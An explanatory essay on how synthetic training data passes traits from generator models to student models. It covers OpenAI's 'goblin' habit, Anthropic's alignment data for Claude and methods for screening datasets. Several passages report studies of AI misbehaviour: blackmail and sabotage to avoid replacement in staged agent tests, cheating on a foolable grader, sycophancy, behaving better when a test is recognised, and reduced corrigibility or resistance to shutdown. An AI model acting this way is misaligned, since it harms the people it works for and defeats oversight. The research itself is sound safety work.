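DeepSeek deliberately fine-tuned its smaller models on R1's text. A company's older models can also shape its newer ones unintentionally, when text the older models wrote during training ends up in later training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case, in which the GPT-5 models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

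### How OpenAI traced the habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

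The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked them to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

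(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt itself explains some of this, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. But OpenAI also suspected its training, which had used reinforcement learning with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Using Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

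If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, and 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The tendency is probably real, but its size is unknown because the figure counts only the direction of each difference. The audit also doesn't show that the words themselves caused the higher scores. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Someone could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same output and scoring it again.

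### From a reward to training data

If reinforcement learning rewards playful outputs and some of them mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to mention goblins as well as to be playful. OpenAI says this can lead to a feedback loop, in which developers reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the model trained on them mentions goblins more readily. Later reinforcement learning then has more outputs that mention goblins to reward.

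In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns the accidental words in its examples along with the intended style. If the examples are reused without the Nerdy prompt, the student model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

The initial preference can be slight. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had people choose between pairs of scientific abstracts that differed in how many of a chat model's favourite words they contained. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, people chose the abstract with more of these words only 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward think that preference training turns small leanings like this one into noticeable habits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an extreme case from OpenAI's earlier work, in which a team trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties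 scored unusually well, so the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding.

The goblin habit thus differs in origin from the stereotypes in the generated biographies, which the generator had before the experiments began. Pretraining presumably taught the GPT-5 models what goblins are and how programmers joke about gremlins, but a score that OpenAI designed made the models mention these creatures more often. A developer who has checked one version of a generator can't assume that the result holds for the next, since reinforcement learning in between may have added a habit.

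### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit too

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it removed the prompt that brought out most of these mentions but did not change the model's weights. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and a further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

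When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed it mentioning goblins and other creatures, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* found the instruction in a document that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. The full wording, reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans any mention of goblins, or of other animals and creatures, that is not "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for launching Codex without the ban. More generally, *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) warns that telling a model to avoid a list of words has limited effect and may backfire.

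### Reuse of outputs or spread of the reward

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training under that prompt, they also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still have been very different. In a hypothetical example, mentions could triple from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

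The goblin habit could have spread in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses under every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can generalise to others. Outputs that mentioned goblins could also have been reused in the SFT data. OpenAI mentions both explanations, and its evidence fits both. Timing might help to separate them, because outputs from a training run cannot enter SFT data until the model has written them. If goblins became more common without the prompt during a single reinforcement learning run, that would point to generalisation. OpenAI does not specify whether its measurements covered one run or several models.

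An experiment with four copies of one model could show whether the reward or the data contributed more to the goblin habit. Two copies would train with the Nerdy reward and two without it. In each pair, one copy would then train on SFT data containing the creature outputs, and the other on the same data with those outputs replaced by creature-free answers to the same prompts. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It changed the reward and the data at about the same time, so even if a model stopped mentioning goblins entirely, it would be unclear which change had mattered more.

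*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside evidence that a rewarded habit can spread by generalisation alone, without anyone reusing the model's outputs for SFT. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that could be fooled. The model ended up cheating in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

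Distinctive personas seem to confine a habit better. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned small models to mention goblins, each under a different system prompt, and compared the rate of mentions under that prompt with the average rate under other prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the rate was 60.1% under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, so most of the habit carried over. When a model was trained under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the difference was 61.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues argue that a habit spreads further when the training prompt brings out a persona close to the model's default one. On that view, a habit trained under a persona as distinctive as Nerdy should have stayed mostly within that persona.

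Earlier training can undo this confinement. When a model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the average difference for three later training prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop is expected, because the first round of training had already put goblins into ordinary answers. But it also made an unrelated habit, sycophancy, spread further. The difference in how often the model confirmed a user's wrong solution fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, creature words in general SFT data could have made the Nerdy reward spread more widely, and the two explanations would strengthen each other. However, these were small models, and all of their goblin SFT examples contained the word, a much higher share than OpenAI's models are likely to have seen.

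Zhao and colleagues found a way to largely confine the habit to the training prompt. Alongside the goblin examples, they trained Llama on answers that its original version had generated without a system prompt, before it acquired the habit. The rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 5.4%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.7%.

### Finding the word without knowing it in advance

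OpenAI's first check included goblins only because one researcher had happened to notice some. Comparing the frequencies of all words doesn't depend on such luck. For each word,

frequency ratio = frequency in generated text / frequency in reference text

and the words with the highest ratios are candidates for a closer look. Paech and colleagues computed this from 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model, with human writing as the reference. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the output of Google's Gemma-3-12B as in human text. Nobody had to suspect the name beforehand.

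Whether a word counts as overused depends on the reference text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend human text of the same genre and purpose, because a word that is excessive in technical support may be normal in a fantasy story. An earlier version of the model can also serve as the reference. Juzek and Ward had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the tuned version's. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the real abstracts.

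Comparing all of GPT-5.1's output with its predecessor's would have been a weak test for the goblin habit. A 175% rise is a ratio of 2.75, which could easily be overlooked in a list where "nuanced" has a ratio above 80. Comparing Nerdy responses with other responses would have been far more sensitive, since "goblin" had a ratio of about 78 in the later figures. But a playful prompt legitimately makes many words more frequent, so OpenAI would also have needed to compare successive versions of the model on the same requests with the same Nerdy prompt. If a creature word kept becoming more frequent across those versions, that would have suggested that training was the cause. OpenAI could have run this comparison on the reinforcement learning outputs before reusing any of them for SFT.

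The test needs a lot of text when the word is rare. Suppose "goblin" appears twice per million words in the reference. In a patch of one million words, a 175% rise would mean five or six mentions, but five or more would turn up about one time in twenty even with no real rise. In a patch of 100 million words, it would mean 550 mentions instead of 200, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

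High ratios also have to be interpreted in context. Juzek and Ward's list included "radar", although preference training had probably not favoured it. OpenAI concluded that most uses of "frog" in GPT-5.5's data were legitimate, so filtering out every example with the word would mostly have deleted good ones. Wu and colleagues suggest reporting both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a human judge finds it unwarranted.

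Tests for copied phrases could miss a habit like this one. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) checked whether a model trained on synthetic examples of how to reduce bias had picked up their wording. In the model's answers to 50 prompts, 7.02% of five-word sequences matched the training examples, compared with 5.30% for the model without this training, and no answer was a near copy. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a model could mention goblins in a different sentence each time without adding any five-word matches.

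Trying a few prompts is even less reliable. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reported asking five GPT-5 models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, goblins came up in 2 of 50 answers, and in none of the ten from GPT-5.5. The post took this and similar tests as evidence against a cause in preference training, but OpenAI's audit later pointed to a reward. A habit that appears in 1% of responses has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten answers, and about 300 answers are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

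### A skewed judgement has no word to count

The goblin mentions did little harm, and OpenAI could trace them by searching for the same few words in users' conversations, in the outputs that the reward had scored, and in the SFT data. A trait carried by unrelated numbers is harder to find because a reader can't see any sign of it in them. A skewed judgement is between the two in difficulty, because it is present in the content but may have no characteristic vocabulary.

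If the Nerdy reward had favoured answers that take the user's side in an argument, the same loop could have spread that tendency, and a list of word frequencies might not have revealed it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, when OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o excessively validating. OpenAI later withdrew the update. They also describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on consequential tasks and affirmed more false beliefs, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

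Some stock phrases of praise would probably have become more common in such models, and comparing phrase frequencies might have caught those. But a model can endorse a false belief without using any of them, and Wu and colleagues warn that banning words can change the wording without changing the judgement. OpenAI could search for creature words to find candidate examples to remove, but to remove a habit of siding with the user, it would have to check whether the user was right in each example.

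## Generated stories and advice used to align Claude

OpenAI's models passed on their goblins by accident, but Anthropic has deliberately trained Claude on text that Claude wrote, to change how it reasons about ethical choices. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, such data nearly eliminated a serious fault. This is one of the clearest cases of synthetic data successfully correcting a model.

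### The fault and its probable cause

Agentic misalignment occurs when a model working as an agent, with tools such as email and little supervision, takes a harmful action that would help it reach a goal or avoid replacement. In one staged test, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The people in these tests were fictional, and the original study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

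Kutasov and colleagues investigated whether their own training had rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that it happened mainly because most of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools, so in the tests the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably including a good deal of science fiction. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

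### Right actions and the reasons for them

The researchers first tried training on situations much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted. After training on them, Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions on three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

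The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt of the model that wrote the responses, for example to oppose deception, and to argue openly against an unjust rule but leave the final decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the student learned to respond this way without them. The best version brought the rate down to about 3%. The model resisted temptation in both datasets, but with the added instructions it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

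A third dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", is less like the tests because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written under ethical instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
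| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

### Six steps to a piece of advice

The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The pipeline for the advice data starts from it:

1. Break the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
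3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, with guidance on making it more realistic.
5. Generate a first answer under a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to follow it as closely as possible.

In an example that Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, a security architect for a power grid asks Claude about automated defences against hackers. Staff must approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect wonders whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25%. Claude declines to recommend a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

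Leaving out the fourth step raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth step, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, hardly better than with no patch. This is surprising, because a model under ethical instructions had already written the answers in the fifth step, and similar instructions had worked well in scenarios close to the tests. Perhaps a dataset so unlike the tests helps only if its reasoning is unusually good. The rewrite may also have changed the length and tone of the answers, and the experiment doesn't separate those effects from better ethics.

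The generator was Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic wanted the most capable model that behaved well on this material by default, and it rejected Opus 4, which was more prone to agentic misalignment. The precaution was sensible, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report how advice from Opus 4 would have affected a student model.

Sonnet 4 had the fault too, at a rate of 22%, and was also the student in these experiments. A model can therefore write data that corrects its own fault if the instructions and revisions require better behaviour than its default. In the biography experiments, by contrast, Llama trained on its own text without such revision.

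### Generated documents and stories

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that resemble pretraining text, to change what the model believes or expects. Anthropic used SDF to change Claude's expectations of how AIs behave. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers that discussed Claude's constitution. Anthropic also generated openly fictional stories about AIs that followed the constitution, without designing them around blackmail or the other test situations. It then trained a base model on this material, followed by ordinary chats.

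Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% above, because they come from a different starting model and from the blackmail test alone. Some of the stories portrayed good mental health, with characters who set boundaries or stayed calm in hard conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

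The researchers also turned documents into chats in which a user asked about Claude's values and Claude answered with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas the chats may have taught the model that an assistant invents answers on this subject.

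### How a passed test can hide a fault

When a developer trains a model on situations close to a test, the test result stops being a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas of each of ten kinds, and a test covers only one kind. Before training, the test result is a fair estimate of the overall rate. Training on that kind alone could lower the test result from 20% to zero while the overall rate fell only to 18%.

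Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the agentic misalignment test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were not trained on those scenarios. Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. That score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 itself, because it and Sonnet 4.5 were the only two released models trained on such scenarios.

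A model may also learn to recognise a staged temptation. In Anthropic's original study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Training on thousands of examples of resisting obvious traps could widen that difference without improving behaviour outside tests.

The advice data passed a harder check because it was so unlike the tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

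### Whether the improvement lasts

Anthropic also checked whether later training would erase the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had first trained on constitutional documents. After all four went through reinforcement learning, the versions that had started out better aligned were still better aligned. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it was more likely to preserve the improvement than training for coding or mathematics would be.

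OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 generated documents about AIs that chose the aligned action, and trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned one. Both then went through reasoning training but no safety training. The first model did better on questions similar to the documents. The two mostly scored about the same on realistic chat tests, and neither differed on agent tests from a third copy trained without such documents. One of the few exceptions was blackmail, where the first model did better.

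The experiments differed in too many ways to identify the cause. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices, while many of Anthropic's discussed the principles of a constitution. Anthropic also did alignment training after training on the documents, a step OpenAI deliberately left out.

### What else the student may learn

The generator's reasoning made the patch effective, so Anthropic could not keep only the generator's correct actions and discard most of its prose. The student therefore had to imitate how the generator thinks and writes, including any unwanted habits. Because the generator and student were the same model, hidden signals like those in the number lists could also have passed between them.

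A student trained on many answers like the power-grid one could learn to respect human oversight of dangerous systems, but it could also learn to avoid giving a number when someone asks for one. A reviewer checking the power-grid answer against the constitution would probably approve it. One example can't show how common such answers are in the dataset.

Anthropic had noticed some of the generator's habits. In its prompt for writing documents, it bans the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. In its guidance for revising prompts, it criticizes system prompts that begin "You are" and users who introduce themselves by name or write unusually tidy messages. As with the goblins, such rules catch only habits that a reader can spot.

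Training a model on one good value can also change its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen or weaken the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer therefore can't rely on a value's description to foresee the side effects of training on it. The paper also cites work by Arora and others in which training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

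### Comparing generators

Kutasov and colleagues don't compare generators on traits unrelated to the fault, such as political opinions or variety of style. They chose Sonnet 4 because it behaved well on the problem at hand, which is little evidence of what else it might pass on. Finding out would require giving several generators the same scenarios and constitution, then testing the student models for more than misalignment.

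A small study outside Anthropic compared generators, though only on the trait the training was meant to teach. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used one set of templates to generate documents associating AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 documents from each of three generators. On questions about animal welfare, the trained models scored 46.7% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the generator, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with xAI's Grok-4-Fast.

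The choice of generator seems to matter even when the instructions are identical. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only one student per generator, so some of the difference between students may come from chance in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also scored the answers, and it may have favoured students that had learned its way of writing.

Their other experiments suggest that an unrelated trait can change too. A student trained on the animal documents deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept changes to its values than a control student trained on documents about urban density. Based on a small set of questions, Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that it had become less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept human correction. An untrained model and one trained on animal documents scored almost the same on a standard corrigibility benchmark (0.365 and 0.367), so a developer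 relying on it would have had no warning.

### The same examples, different values

The effect of a patch also depends on what the student learned before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on generated documents that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set explained the tastes by valuing affordability and the other by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The first copy came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

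The same method reduced agentic misalignment. Training on documents that explained a set of principles, then on chats that followed those principles, cut the rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on chats with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that a similar method worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and that the chat data instilled the traits even outside the situations it covered.

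Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the student learned from the chats, or just changed its values directly. For a given value, they calculated

interaction = (score with documents and chats − score with chats only) − (score with documents only − score with neither)

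A positive interaction means the documents had more effect when the cheese chats followed. Of the 12 interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04 for affordability, which is indistinguishable from zero. Documents therefore only sometimes determine how a student interprets later examples.

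The result on agentic misalignment held up better, but small amounts of conflicting data weakened it. Baines and colleagues measured a misalignment rate of 6% for Qwen2.5 with the documents and 44% without them. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones deliberately written to oppose the principles, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. Still, a generator that reverted to bad reasoning in one answer out of fifty might undo much of a correction, and a reviewer who read twenty answers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no bad ones.

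Asking the student about its values may not reveal the damage. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught a model a charter for assigning crews to trading ships. When they changed 2% of the later examples to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

### A patch without a generator's prose

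An earlier fix used no model-written text. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, wanted to stop Google's Flan-PaLM models from repeating a user's opinion whether or not it was true. A program took labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as a film review marked as positive, and turned them into true or false claims. It inserted each claim into a template in which a user agreed or disagreed with it at random and asked for the model's view. The correct answer depended only on the label, so the user's opinion did not help predict it.

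Wei and colleagues also removed claims that the student model misclassified when the prompt included no user opinion. Training on claims that the model misclassifies can't teach it to put the truth before the user's opinion, and may teach it to answer at random. In the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, training on the synthetic data produced erratic behaviour without this filter and nearly perfect answers with it.

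After the patch, the models matched the user's view 4.7 to 10% less often on questions without a correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users about absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead began to agree every time. The test included no correct sums, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have passed.

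In the template, every user was a professor with a doctorate in linguistics from one of ten famous universities, and every answer began with the same words. The improvement was largest on tests whose format resembled the template. But anyone can list these regularities by reading the program, which isn't possible with a language model's habits. The human-written text and labels in the public datasets could still introduce biases.

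This approach suits faults that a developer can correct with a simple rule and a known answer. A template can't produce a new argument for each ethical dilemma, and in Anthropic's experiments, training on examples chosen only because they showed the right action reduced misalignment by just seven percentage points.

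## Screening a synthetic dataset before training

A developer can check a generated dataset before a full training run. They can examine how the data was produced, the generator, the text itself, or, in the most technical checks, how the student's probabilities and activations respond to the text. No check catches every trait, and most are weak on at least one of the three routes by which a generator's traits can enter.

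| Check | Biased content | Skewed or narrowed distribution | Signal unrelated to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of how the data came about | Shows what to look for | Shows what to look for | Shows whether generator and student share a checkpoint |
| Tests of the generator | For the traits tested | For the traits tested | For the traits tested |
| Comparison with real data | For the features counted | For the features counted | Only if it changes simple frequencies |
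| Keyword filters, readers and model judges | When it is explicit | Rarely | No |
| Methods that use a model's probabilities or internals | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Recording the generator, prompts and filters

The easiest precaution is to record the generator's exact checkpoint and any fine-tuning, its system prompts and example records, the temperature and random seeds, and every filter that removed examples. A developer can then check whether the generator and student started from the same weights, which largely determines the risk of a hidden signal. The developer can also reproduce the data and then change one setting at a time, which is the simplest way to make a matched control. The record alone does not detect problems in the data.

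The record should include the generator's prompts, even though the student never trains on them. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts about recent events. The system prompt for one dataset told the generator to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The prompt for another described a world in which the fact was true. The researchers removed both prompts before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first kind of data made the student more misaligned on unrelated questions than the second did, although neither contained anything harmful. A developer who kept only the questions and answers would have lost the clearest difference between the two datasets.

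Filters matter because data selection alone can give a model a trait. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) kept only the pairs from an existing preference dataset that best matched a chosen system prompt, as measured by a model's probabilities. Student models trained on those pairs adopted the prompted behaviour, such as answering in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* repeated this with prompts for flattery and for malice, selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. All five student models acquired more of the trait than they did from a random selection, and four of them were unrelated to the model that selected the data. A developer who gives a model a persona and has it pick the "best" examples may be doing a milder version of the same thing.

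### What the European template asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what the summary must contain. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must list synthetic data as a source, alongside public and private datasets, scraped material and user data. The Commission limited the detail required for some sources to protect trade secrets.

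The template has fields for the modality of synthetic data and the models that generated it. These entries could help a buyer of generated text trace which older models shaped the generator, at least one or two steps back. It has no fields for the generation prompts, the seeds, the filters used to select examples or the results of any bias test. Two developers could therefore file the same entry even if they used different kinds of the false-fact data described above.

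### Testing the generator for chosen traits

Testing the generator is the only check that covers all three routes, because a generator without a trait can't pass it on. The test has to use the same system prompt as the generation run, since the prompt may create the trait. It should also include ordinary requests that leave details open, like the neutral biography prompt, because a model's default choices can differ from the opinions it states.

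Short tests work fairly well for strong traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 20 to 40 prompts per trait, and a judge model scored the answers. A model was classified as expressing a trait naturally if its average score was 70 or more. The paper compared these results with those from a longer procedure, which pushes the model towards each trait at five layers and six strengths and takes about 13 GPU-hours per trait. The two methods classified 49 of 53 traits the same way in one model and 46 of 52 in the other.

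This agreement is less informative about weak traits. A generator that scored 30 would fall below the threshold, yet thousands of its examples could still shift a student by a few points. The test also covers only the traits on the developer's list, and only under the conditions included in the prompts. The Qwen teacher that answered in French when a question contained a woman's name would have passed any test without women's names in it.

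### Comparing the data with real examples

A comparison with real data should cover how often each group appears, what the text or images associate with each group, and how varied the text or images are. In the surgeon example, the patch would pass the first comparison because half of its biographies are about women, but it would fail the second because family comes up in 40% of the generated women's biographies and only 10% of the real ones.

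Smaller differences are harder to establish. Suppose the generator mentioned family in 14% of women's biographies instead of 40%. With 500 generated and 200 real biographies of women, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. Generating more text would barely help, because even with unlimited generated biographies, the 200 real ones would leave a standard error of 2.1 points.

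False alarms grow with the number of comparisons. A developer who tests 1,000 words or topics for a difference at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 false alarms, even if nothing is wrong with the dataset. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more small real differences. One compromise is to search half the data for candidates and test only those on the other half.

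For variety, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, combine three measures into one distance. The measures are the range of vocabulary, how steeply the frequency of word sequences falls off towards the rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Generated text tends to score lower on vocabulary and disagreement and to have fewer rare sequences. If f is the list of the three measures for the dataset, then

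distance = √((f − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ holds the averages for human text and Σ describes how the measures vary together in human text. The result is like a number of standard deviations, adjusted so that two overlapping measures don't count twice.

A simple alarm threshold gave about four times as many false alarms as intended. Myakala and colleagues brought the rate close to its target by stabilising the estimate of Σ and setting the threshold on a separate pool of clean text. Their experiments were small and in English only. They also designed the method to find machine-written text in a corpus of unknown origin, but a developer who generated the patch already knows that it is machine-written. For that developer, the separate measures are more useful than the total because they show whether rare wording has disappeared, though not which groups or viewpoints disappeared with it.

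Frequency checks can also occasionally reveal a hidden signal, as with the number lists from Pythia teachers, if the developer can compare them with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher.

### Why filters and model judges miss so much

Keyword filters find words chosen in advance, and model judges find content that looks wrong in a single example. Wang and colleagues applied a keyword filter and GPT-4o to data built to favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and neither detected any of the four biases. The test was demanding because people and language models had already removed everything visibly related to those subjects.

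The false-fact datasets had not been filtered in this way to defeat the harm detectors, but the result was nearly the same. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76 to 99% of examples in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The detectors worked as intended, but the false-fact data caused harm without containing harmful content.

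People often can't tell from reading a dataset how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in other contexts. They showed some of these datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers, who chose which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess was right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

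The model's lead over the researchers is partly an artefact. About two thirds of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, and the model often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers' score. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The search selected for datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so both might do better on a typical patch. But such datasets also occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after deployment to have made the model less honest.

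A judge related to the generator may also favour student models trained on that generator's data. *Preference Leakage*, a 2026 ICLR paper, found this bias when the generator was the judge itself, a model with shared ancestry, or another model from the same family. The paper's leakage score measures how far a student's win rate rises above average when its own generator is the judge. The score reached 28.7% on the Arena-Hard benchmark when judge and generator were the same model. A judge with a different product name isn't necessarily independent. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes judges that learn to prefer a teacher's answers by training on that teacher's evaluations.

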